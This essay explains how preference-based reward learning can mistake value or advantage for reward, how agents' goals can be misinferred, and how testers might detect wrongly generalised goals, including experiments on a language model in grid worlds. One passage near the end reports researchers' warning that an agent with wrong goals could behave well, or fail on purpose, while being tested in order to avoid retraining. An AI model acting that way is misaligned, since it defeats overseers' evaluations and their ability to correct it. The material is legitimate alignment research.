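The usual method shows a person two short clips of behaviour, such as a few seconds of a video game, and asks which is better. It assumes that the person adds up the rewards in each clip and chooses between the totals, R and R′, by the same formula that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents. The person prefers the first clip with probability

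1 / (1 + e^−(R − R′))

In this model of choice, a person picks a clip whose total reward is 1 higher 73% of the time, and one whose total is 2 higher 88% of the time. The program isn't given the rewards. It searches for the reward function that makes the person's recorded choices most probable, and designers then train an agent to collect as much of that reward as possible. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) lists ChatGPT and Llama 2 among the systems whose developers used this model. In those systems, the clips are a language model's replies.

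But people think about what will happen after a clip ends. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so the formula predicts that people tend to prefer the first. The researchers also collected people's choices between clips from a simulated grid world. A model based on how far each clip departs from the best decisions predicted these choices better than the sum of rewards did.

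The mother also thinks ahead. Suppose the assistant shows her a clip of one year in each job, and both clips end before her child's first day at school. She picks the year in job X because of what she expects to happen afterward. The assistant's formula counts only what is in the clip, so the assistant attributes her choice to her rank.

### A small error with a large effect

Marklund and colleagues call this error conflation. Let r be the person's real reward for each state, V* the value of each state if the agent acts as well as possible, and r̂ the reward the program has learned. They don't discount later rewards, so they measure a state's value by how much more than the long-run average the agent can expect to collect from there. The learned reward conflates reward and value if

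c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only stretch and shift the scale, which makes no difference to which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. If it is 1, the program has learned the value and treats it as the reward.

An environment with three states illustrates what conflation can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε at each step and reaches a middle state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, where the reward is M. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

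Let M be 20 and ε be 1%. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one step in the middle state and one at the goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, the best possible result.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the middle state +1. Under this reward, an agent that always moves on earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while an agent that stays in the middle earns 1 per step. So the trained agent goes to the middle state and never leaves. Its real reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Any learned reward above about 0.198 for the middle state has the same effect.

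The table shows how much conflation this takes. It shifts the values so that the common state is at zero.

| State | Real reward | Value | Learned reward, β = 0.05 | Learned reward, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 18.6 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 | 19.98 |

The middle state is unpleasant but almost as valuable as the goal, because it is one step away from 20 points. Mixing in 10% of the value is enough to make the state look rewarding, and the agent gets stuck when β is above about 6%.

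The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that is best according to the learned reward has a real reward of −1 per step. The environment can depend on the degree of conflation, so the theorem doesn't imply that slight conflation is dangerous in every environment. For example, with M at 20 and ε at 1%, conflation of 5% does no harm.

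The mother's assistant gave bad advice only after she moved, but this agent fails in the same environment where the program learned its reward. A program's mistaking a means for an end can therefore do damage even when the environment stays the same, though a change of environment can reveal the mistake.

### How ordinary choices produce conflation

The second theorem shows how a program could learn value instead of reward. Suppose people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, but the program is designed as if people counted only rewards. People compare pairs of single steps that begin in the same state. If the program has unlimited data, and the comparisons link all the states directly or through other states, the reward it learns equals the value plus a constant.

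Both clips begin in the same state, so the reward for that state cancels out, leaving the difference in value between the two states where the clips end. The program's formula has a difference in reward in the same place, so the program fits the choices perfectly by using the values as rewards. A designer who checks how well the program predicts people's choices will therefore see nothing wrong.

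The third theorem puts this learned reward into the three-state environment. The agent gets stuck in the middle whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

With ε at 1%, the right-hand side is about 1.01. The agent loses 1 point by going to the goal, so the trip is worthwhile only if M is above 1. The agent therefore gets stuck in almost every case where the goal is worth pursuing. If the clips are longer, the program learns a mixture of reward and value, which can also trap the agent.

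### Does this happen in real environments?

Marklund and colleagues proved their first theorem only for the three-state environment. They say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, because a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect similar failures when the agent can't often visit the states with high reward and can often visit some state that has high value but a reward well below average. They leave a general theorem to future work.

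Marklund and colleagues' best example comes from a 2018 experiment in which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent can collect the reward for doing so only once, but it can stand on the ladder indefinitely. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits conflation, although Marklund and colleagues proposed this explanation after the fact, for an experiment they didn't run.

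Another of these agents, in the game *Private Eye*, kept walking back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Marklund and colleagues don't count this as conflation. The agent sometimes jumped towards the window and missed, so they think the learned reward function may have rewarded it for almost catching the suspect.

Another hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist the urge to wash their hands for one minute, then for longer and longer periods. A program that learned its reward from therapists' choices might reward each short success. Once the patient is cured, the program can earn no more of these rewards, so it does better by asking for one minute again and again. A provider would probably notice and fix this, but the program might then settle on some other intermediate step.

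The mother's case also meets both conditions. Her child gets a school place once, but she can stay in the low-paid job for decades. An assistant that rewards her rank would advise her to keep job X after her child had left school, even if she never moved to another town.

### When the learned reward is an advantage

Knox and colleagues reach a milder conclusion about the usual method. They suppose that people judge each action by how it compares with the best one available. The advantage of action a in state s is

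A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible, and V* is the total it can expect if it acts as well as possible from the start. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. If people choose clips by total advantage but the program is designed to interpret their choices as based on total reward, it learns advantages and treats them as rewards.

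Exact advantages are safe to use as rewards in the environment they were calculated for. The agent gets a negative reward for any action except the best one, so it learns to take the best one. In the three-state environment, staying in the middle has an advantage of −1.19 and moving on has an advantage of 0, so the agent moves on. It also learns faster because it finds out immediately whether an action was good.

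This is a special case of an older result about reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards to speed up its learning. Shaping can backfire. One simulated bicycle earned extra reward for getting closer to its goal, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged if the new reward has the form

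r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. Without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of extra reward is sure to be safe.

For the bicycle, let γ be 1 and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. The bicycle then loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding towards it, so a full circle earns nothing extra. If we use V* as the potential and each action has only one possible result, the formula becomes r + γV*(s′) − V*(s), which is the advantage.

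But a program only estimates advantages. A choice between two actions in the same state shows how they compare, but it can't show that the program has overestimated both. Suppose the program overestimates the advantages of both actions in the middle state by 2. Staying then earns 0.81 per step, while moving on earns 2 every 102 steps, so the agent gets stuck again.

When two clips begin in the same state and each action always has the same result, a person who compares total advantages makes the same choices as one who compares bootstrapped returns. A program that learns values from these choices compares actions correctly, but it adds an amount that depends on the starting state. In the middle state this amount is 19.8, which is more than enough to trap the agent. This helps to reconcile the two papers, because the same choices can be harmful or harmless depending on whether the method keeps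 the added amount close to zero.

Knox and colleagues used 1,080 runs on small grid worlds to test how often such errors matter, with choices generated by their own model of how people choose. In each run, they compared an agent that treated the estimated advantages as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs.

In 73 of those, the researchers could use the loops in the environment, paths that lead back to where they started, to predict which agent would do better. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that adds up rewards will go round it forever, which is bad if the task is supposed to end. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should carry on.

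Some of the clips can be extended past the end of the task, with nothing more happening. Knox and colleagues found that this brought the estimate for the best action in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the problem completely. They warn designers against relying on the usual method just because it often works.

They also suggest why the method has worked well for language models. Developers usually treat each reply as a separate task, so the model is trained to give the highest-scoring reply without considering later reward. That is the right way to use advantages. It would also work in the three-state environment, where an agent that treated value as reward but looked only one step ahead would leave the middle state, worth 18.6, for the goal, worth 19.8. Developers would lose this protection if they trained a model to maximise the same learned reward over a whole conversation.

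### Carrying an advantage to a new town

An advantage depends on where each action leads, so it can become wrong when the environment changes. Suppose the mother values a place at a good school as much as 80,000 in pay. She takes a job for one year, and her child then either gets a place or doesn't. The figures below are in thousands.

| Job | Pay | Total in old town | Advantage in old town | Total in new town | Advantage in new town |
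| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 50 | 130 | 0 | 130 | −50 |
| Y | 100 | 100 | −30 | 180 | 0 |

In the old town, only job X comes with a school place, but in the new town her child gets a place whichever job she takes. An assistant that learned the old advantages and treats them as rewards still scores X at 0 and Y at −30, so it recommends X and she loses 50,000. An assistant that learned how much she values pay and schooling can add these up again for the new town and recommend Y.

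Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a reward as "entangled" with the environment. The result about shaping still holds in every environment, as long as the formula uses the state that the action actually leads to. Suppose the potential is 130 before she chooses, 80 with a school place and 0 without one. In the old town, the shaped reward for job Y is 100 + 0 − 130 = −30. In the new town it should be 100 + 80 − 130 = 50, which beats the 0 for job X. The assistant goes wrong because it stored −30 as a fixed reward for job Y, although that number partly depended on the old town's schools.

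A person's false beliefs can cause the same error even if nobody changes environments. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that has to reach a treasure on a grid. The person judging its moves believes, wrongly, that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so they approve of moves to the left. The advantages that follow from this belief are correct for the grid the person imagines. If the program learns them and uses them as rewards on the real grid, the robot will keep trying to move left at the left-hand edge, where it gets nowhere.

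Fu and colleagues propose a remedy for programs that learn by watching an expert act rather than by asking for comparisons. Their program learns a reward that depends only on the current state, together with a potential that accounts for any shaping. If the true reward also depends only on the state, each action in a given state always has the same result, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states are connected, then the learned reward matches the true reward and the potential matches the value function, each up to a constant. In tests on simulated control tasks, the learned rewards still led to good behaviour after the environment changed considerably, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

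Making the reward depend only on the state isn't enough by itself, since Marklund and colleagues' program also learned a reward for each state but learned the value instead. Fu and colleagues' program can represent the value separately from the reward, and it also learns from different evidence, an expert's behavior. An expert in the three-state environment always leaves the middle state, which would make no sense if being there were as rewarding as one would infer from the choices between single steps.

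### Separating ends from means

Marklund and Van Roy propose a similar separation for programs that learn from comparisons. Their program assumes that people judge clips by the bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + V(s_T)

where s_T is the state in which the clip ends. V is the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The program learns r and V together, then trains the agent on r alone.

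The two most informative clips to show the mother would both end with her child at the good school. She earns the same in both, but she is ahead of her colleagues in one and behind them in the other. V cancels out because the clips end in the same state. If she doesn't care which one happens, she doesn't want rank for its own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this method recovers what a person wants under two main conditions. First, some reward function must express the person's preferences about the long-run future. Second, the person must judge every clip by imagining how it would continue, using the same picture of the world each time. That picture can be completely wrong about how the world works, but in it, the state in which a clip ends must not permanently affect how often the agent visits each state. A mother who thinks that a good school will change the rest of her child's life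 may not meet this last requirement.

The program also needs the right comparisons. In the second theorem, all the clips are single steps from a shared starting state, so the reward cancels out of every choice. A program that assumed the bootstrapped return would learn V from this data but nothing about r. To work out r, it would have to combine V with an accurate model of the environment, and the person's estimates would have to be accurate too.

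Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 by 5 grid. Two simulated people wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, while the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices as a result, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal was worth 1 and every other square was worth 0.

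Learning was much slower when the simulated people gave more weight to the future. Showing them clips that ended in the same square sped it up again. The simulated people chose according to the model that the program assumed, so the test shows that the method can work if real people choose this way, but not whether they do.

The next table summarises Marklund and Van Roy's analysis of what happens when the program's assumption is wrong. "Yes" means that, with unlimited data of the right kind, the program learns a reward that matches the person's preferences.

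| What the person compares | Program assumes rewards | Program assumes advantages | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards in the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantages, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantages, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions, but it fails if people compare advantages and have false beliefs about the environment. Even if their beliefs are correct, the "Yes" for advantages applies only to the environment those beliefs describe. An assistant that learned from the mother's advantages in the old town could still recommend job X in the new one.

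So it matters how people judge clips, and this is still uncertain. In Knox and colleagues' data, human choices fit advantages better than sums of rewards. That is evidence that people think beyond the end of a clip, but it doesn't establish that they follow the bootstrapped return. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that getting from rewards to preferences requires assumptions, including one about how value relates to preference, so the choice of model can't be avoided. In their more recent paper, Marklund and colleagues warn that separating ends from means perfectly may be too difficult, and that separating them imperfectly may not be enough in environments like their three-state example.

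Designers can reduce the ambiguity by collecting choices from more than one environment, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) notes in its discussion of earlier work. If the assistant had also seen the mother choose jobs in a town with open schools, it would have seen her take job Y and could have ruled out a strong wish for rank. Designers can also train a new agent on the learned reward in a changed environment to see what it does. Both approaches require designers to suspect in advance that schools matter, and choosing training levels for an agent requires similar foresight.

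## How can a wrongly generalised goal be detected?

The mother's assistant saw choices that fitted two different rewards, and it settled on the wrong one. Anyone trying to identify an agent's goal has the same problem, and the agent may also be bad at pursuing that goal. A villager who takes job X over job Y in the city may want to be ahead of its peers and know how to achieve that, or it may want purchasing power and consistently pursue it badly. The difference matters to anyone who advises the villager, because only a villager who wants purchasing power would be glad to hear that job Y's pay buys more.

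### Why choices alone don't reveal a goal

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats an agent's behaviour as the result of a hidden reward and a hidden planner. The planner turns the reward into choices, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

Even if we knew every choice the villager would ever make, and it always took the job with the higher relative income, at least four explanations would fit its choices.

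| Reward | Planner |
| --- | --- |
| Own income minus peers' income | Always picks the option with the most reward |
| Peers' income minus own income | Always picks the option with the least reward |
| None | Picks the higher relative income, whatever the reward |
| Purchasing power | Picks the higher relative income, whatever the reward |

The four agents agree about every possible pair of jobs, so watching them for longer won't help. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Therefore, if an assistant knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, the person might have a reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

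Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward. For any pair that fits the behaviour, a few lines can be added to this program to run the planner on the reward, which gives the behaviour itself. A few more lines can then call this behaviour a planner and set the reward to zero. The new program is only those few lines longer, so the explanation that the agent wants nothing and just behaves this way is always among the simplest. Similarly, the program for the perverse villager, who wants to be behind and always fails, is only two minus signs longer than the program for the competent villager, who wants to be ahead.

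This argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express their few extra steps briefly. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a real person is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to include many details about biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

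People judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. They argue that nobody could have derived these "normative assumptions" from observation alone.

### What an assumption about the planner adds

Even a rough assumption about how well people perform can rule out many candidate rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from several imperfect people at once. Someone declares how far each person may fall short of the best possible result, and the method discards every reward under which that person would have fallen further short.

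Suppose the villager never gives up more than 10,000 a year by its own standards. If it wanted purchasing power, it would have given up 50,000 by taking job X, so we can rule out that reward. If it wanted to be behind its peers, job X would score −25,000 and job Y +100,000, so it would have given up 125,000, and we can rule out that reward too. Wanting a higher relative income remains possible, and so does wanting nothing, since an indifferent villager loses nothing by taking either job.

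Kim and colleagues prove that adding data never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. One of their guarantees holds even if no one in the data is close to optimal, as long as the data cover enough situations. But we still have to declare how close to optimal the villager's choices are. If they are worse than we declared, we may have discarded the true reward.

In simulations described in *Human irrationality*, a program given an accurate model of a person's irrationality learned more about the person's reward than it could have learned from someone perfectly rational. In one grid, a rational person always detours around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether or not the smaller one is worth anything. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it's worth something, so only that person's path can be used to infer whether the smaller reward has any value.

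The same thing happened in a driving simulation. The cosine similarity between the inferred and true rewards, which is 1 when both weigh everything in the same proportions, was 0.999 for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 0.350 for drivers who planned seven steps ahead. It was lower for the more far-sighted drivers because they behaved in much the same way whatever their reward.

However, when the program wrongly treated systematic biases as random slips, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to avoid this. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the researchers could check the program's answers against their true rewards, which isn't possible with a real villager.

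### Evidence from several environments

If we assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, we can learn much more about its goal by observing it in different environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the agent's rewards. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. The second arises because a single environment may not force the agent to choose between the things it might want.

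In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x of a maze. It may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which some of those paths cross. Moving the walls and watching where the agent goes can show which is true. Its behaviour in one new maze shows that y is rewarding too, and its behaviour in another shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4.

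Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can build any environment from a given set of states needs few experiments to learn an agent's rewards. The first experiments let the agent choose between pairs of states in which it could stay forever. Each experiment tests many pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent prefers the state to a 50% chance of the best, the next experiment offers a 75% chance, and so on. With 100 states, about 20 experiments are enough to estimate every reward to within 1% of the range.

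Using only one environment can give much worse estimates of the rewards. Amin and Singh simulated a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried to infer these rewards from each of 100 random mazes separately, using several settings of a standard method. Even the best combination of maze and settings got some square's reward wrong by more than 5 on average.

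An observer doesn't always have to identify the reward completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer if the environments it was learned from differ enough, meaning that no environment's rules can be reproduced by adding up multiples of the others'.

Most experimenters can't build any environment they like, and demonstrations take effort to collect. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a program that chooses from a fixed set of environments. The program first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the least certain parts of the reward. In a set of 100 mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as a program that cycled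 through the mazes did with 100.

The next table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, that the learned rewards produced in any of 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The environments used for learning were either all about equally different from one another or a mixture of similar and unusual ones.

| How the program chose environments | Equally different | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
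| One environment throughout | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Most informative next | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the environments were equally different, nearly all the improvement came from using more than one environment. Choosing them carefully mattered in the mixed set, where cycling through the list wasted many demonstrations on environments where there was little left to learn.

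None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann by itself, because the perverse villager would behave exactly like the competent one in every maze and every city. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and Villin and colleagues assume one that departs from the optimum only in a known, random way. But the two replies can be combined. If we assume that the villager usually gets what it wants, we can rule out the perverse and indifferent explanations, and a few well-chosen offers can distinguish between the others.

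### A test for the villager

Suppose we think the villager wants either purchasing power or the largest possible lead over its peers. We could offer it the following pairs of jobs in the city, where prices are fixed. For each job, the villager's pay is listed first and its peers' pay second, both in thousands.

| First job | Second job | If it wants a lead | If it wants purchasing power | Purpose |
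| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, peers 60 | 100, peers 60 | Second | Second | Checks that it can compare salaries |
| 80, peers 60 | 80, peers 120 | First | Either | Checks whether peers' pay matters at all |
| 50, peers 25 | 100, peers 200 | First | Second | Sets the two goals against each other |
| 40, peers 50 | 90, peers 70 | Second | Second | Catches an agent that only avoids rich colleagues |
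| 60, peers 30 | 140, peers 100 | Second | Second | Catches an agent that wants the highest ratio |

The third pair is jobs X and Y again, and it gives the most information about these two goals. Suppose that under either hypothesis the villager makes the predicted choice 90% of the time. If it takes job X, then

new odds = old odds × 0.9 / 0.1

so even odds become 9 to 1 in favour of relative income. If it makes the same kind of choice again, and the two choices are independent, the odds become 81 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%.

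The pair with equal salaries is much weaker evidence. A villager who wants purchasing power has no reason to prefer either job, so it takes the one with poorer colleagues half the time. Seeing that choice multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so we would need eight such choices to learn as much as from two choices like X over Y.

The result also depends on our initial estimate. If we thought at first that only one villager in a hundred cared about relative income, the odds after two choices would be 81 to 99, slightly less than even. A third such choice would raise the probability to 88%.

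Repeating a test doesn't always give independent evidence. A computer program that makes no random choices will give the same answer every time we repeat the same offer, so the repeats add no evidence. If the 10% of unexpected choices all come from villagers who misread the contracts in the same way every time, even a new pair of salaries leaves the odds at 9 to 1. The tester should therefore change the amounts, the wording and the order of the jobs, so that one mistake can't produce the whole pattern.

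### Is it able to choose well, and does it go in circles?

If the villager fails the first pair in the table, we can't conclude much from its choice of job X. Even if it passes, it may think prices in the city rise with the neighbours' incomes, as they might in a real city. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that knowing an agent's model of the world can help us predict its decisions in a new environment, because we can then see which decisions look best to the agent. So before we offer X and Y, we should ask the villager what it expects each salary to buy, or let it shop for a while.

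Abdel Sadek and colleagues made a similar check on their maze agents. They confirmed that the agents did well in levels where the proxy and the intended goal agreed. In levels where the goals conflicted, they also measured how much the agents would have earned if the proxy had been the reward, although they never trained the agents on that reward. Agents that did badly at the intended goal did well at the proxy, so they weren't just lost. We could test the villager similarly by offering it 100 pairs like X and Y. If it takes the higher relative income 90 times, it is pursuing something like relative income. If it does so 50 times, it may just be guessing.

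We also can't use the table to detect the earlier agent that chose in cycles because it ignored small differences in peers' pay. On all five pairs, it makes the same choices as the villager who wants the largest lead. We could tell them apart only by offering jobs whose peers earn slightly different amounts, like the three jobs that produced the cycle.

One cycle doesn't prove that a villager's preferences are inconsistent. A consistent villager who mistakenly picks the job they like less 10% of the time will produce a cycle in about 9% of trios of jobs if we offer each pair once, so we need to repeat the offers, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents. If we can't fit the villager's choices by giving each job a single score, neither of our hypotheses is right.

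We should also offer the villager its old salaries for working alone from home. If it still picks the salary from job X, its choice can't depend on being ahead of its colleagues, because it no longer has any. It may be relying on a value it stored when it had colleagues, as people seem to do in transfer tests.

### The same approach with a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model saw a text map of a grid and had to move to a goal square one step at a time. In some grids, it needed a key to open a door on the way. It succeeded every time.

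The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. When it moved off the shortest route to the goal, it moved towards the key 75% of the time. In another grid, the model could take either of two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key there and 76% in matching grids without it.

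A tester who measured only the success rate with no door would have missed this almost entirely. The model usually left the key alone when there was no door, so the key is a mild distraction rather than a rival goal. Arghal and colleagues also rotated and reflected the grids and found no significant change in behaviour, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

They found that the model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. A tester can therefore confuse ability with motivation, as could happen with a villager who struggles with long contracts. The agent might also behave differently because someone is testing it. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals could behave well, or deliberately fail a test, when doing so serves those goals. A villager who knew that the tester would retrain anyone who chose job X might take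 job Y until the tests were over. Arghal and colleagues also think that Amin and Singh's assumptions, such as that the agent always acts optimally, are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

### Methods that don't rely on offering choices

Besides an agent's choices, testers sometimes have the reward that a program learned, records of its training, or access to the network itself.

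| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | A learned reward and a way to judge new agents | Rewards that worked only for the agent trained alongside them | Errors that don't affect behaviour in the environments used for retraining |
| Distance between rewards | Two explicit reward functions and a sample of situations | Disagreements, without training another agent | Whether the disagreements would change behaviour |
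| Prediction from training history | Training records and tests of similar agents | Goals that remain from earlier stages | Features left out of the model |
| Looking inside the network | Access to its internal activity and labelled examples | What information the agent has | Whether the agent acts on that information |

When a program learns a reward from a person's comparisons between clips, an agent usually trains on that reward at the same time and supplies new clips. Researchers tend to judge the method by how well that agent does. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored the new agent by the true reward. They knew the true reward because they had used it to simulate the person's comparisons.

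McKinney and colleagues tested learned rewards by training new agents on them in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They varied how much training the original agent got, and for each setting they learned a reward ten times and trained five new agents on each one. The more training the original agent got, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. The program that learned the reward always received 2,000 comparisons, so the difference wasn't due to less feedback. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent mostly supplies clips of good running, so the program learns little about how to rate the clumsy movements that every new agent starts with.

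In another test, agents had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original agents seldom entered the outer room, so the program had little information about it and sometimes gave squares there a very high reward by accident. Some new agents then earned almost none of the true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward networks fixed this, because the networks were unlikely to share the same error. All the new agents then did at least as well as the original ones.

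These were simple tasks, and the effect of extra training didn't appear in a small grid world. Retraining also tests a reward, so we can't use it to find out directly what an existing agent wants. We could use it to test a reward that an assistant had learned from villagers. A new job-hunting program trained on that reward in the village may pass, because relative income works there. If we train the program in the city and it takes job X, we will see the mistake, but only if the person judging the result knows that job Y buys more there.

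A faster option is to compare the learned reward directly with the intended one. A measure called EPIC first removes any difference due to potential-based shaping, which doesn't change which policy is best. It then puts both rewards on the same scale and measures the average distance between them over a chosen set of situations.

Whether a test detects a wrong goal can depend on which situations it samples. For one-off job choices, we can ignore shaping, rescale each reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and measure the distance between two rewards as their root-mean-square difference. This distance ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 2 for exact opposites. If peers' income doesn't vary across the sampled jobs, the distance between relative income and own income is 0. For the four jobs in the table at the start, it is 1.64. A tester who sampled only jobs with the same peer income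 would therefore accept a reward that leads people to choose job X.

A larger distance between the learned and true rewards needn't mean worse behaviour, either. In the small grid world, McKinney and colleagues found that the EPIC distance began to grow after 400,000 training steps, but the new agents did just as well. Errors matter only if they change which action looks best. Testers also need a formula for the intended reward, and if they had a reliable one, they could often have trained the agent on it.

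Predicting from training history, as Brown and Young did with latent policy gradients, could alert testers to a leftover goal before they run any tests. In the villager's case, they would know to check for a goal of relative income because the villager grew up in a place where pursuing it was rewarded.

### Looking for the goal inside the agent

Looking inside an agent could help in some cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls, which means she stays in and compares cards instead of folding. She may want money and have called because her cards suggest she will probably win, or she may want Bob to like her and have called because his confidence suggests he will win and enjoy it. Her action is the same in both cases, but a copy of the procedure in her head would show whether she calls when she expects to win or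 when she expects to lose.

This works only if we can tell what the parts of the procedure mean. That's easy in a program with a variable named "probability of winning", but a brain or a neural network has no such labels.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, on the language model in the grid world. The probes could recover a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal, as well as some of the model's upcoming moves. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and its longer plans before it reasoned about its next move, and more about the next step afterwards. Its moves were broadly consistent with the recovered map.

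A map like this can help distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. If the model walks to an empty square because its map puts the goal there, its belief is false but its goal is right. If its map is correct and it still goes to the key, something other than the goal is attracting it. But a probe that finds the key on the map doesn't show that the model is pursuing it. Similarly, a probe might find the peers' pay inside our villager even if the villager ignores it when choosing a job. A better test would be to change the pay figure inside the network, leave the contract as it is, and see whether the villager picks a different job.

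Goals may not have a fixed location that a probe could find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. A separate classifier, given a network's raw weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task the network had learned. The paper's explanation is that very different weights can achieve the same goal. This is a problem for reading goals directly from weights, but it is weaker evidence against probes of internal activity, which can follow how a network responds to particular inputs.

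Different parts of an agent can also point to different goals. The critic in the CoinRun agent gave the highest value to the spot in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through. So when testers find a goal inside a network, it is best to treat it as a prediction and check it by giving the agent a choice.

### The variable nobody thought of

We offered the villager jobs that differed in what its peers earned because we already suspected that it cared about relative income. But suppose the highest earners in the village were always the most senior, and the villager learned to value seniority instead. If it would be the most senior person at the firm offering job X and the most junior at the firm offering job Y, it would take X, and we would wrongly conclude that it wants to earn more than its peers.

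More offers of the same kind would make us more confident in this mistake. If seniority and relative income both predict a choice with 90% probability, observing that choice multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1. A thousand such choices would leave those odds unchanged, while making purchasing power look less and less likely. The earlier odds of 81 to 1 compare only the two hypotheses we wrote down.

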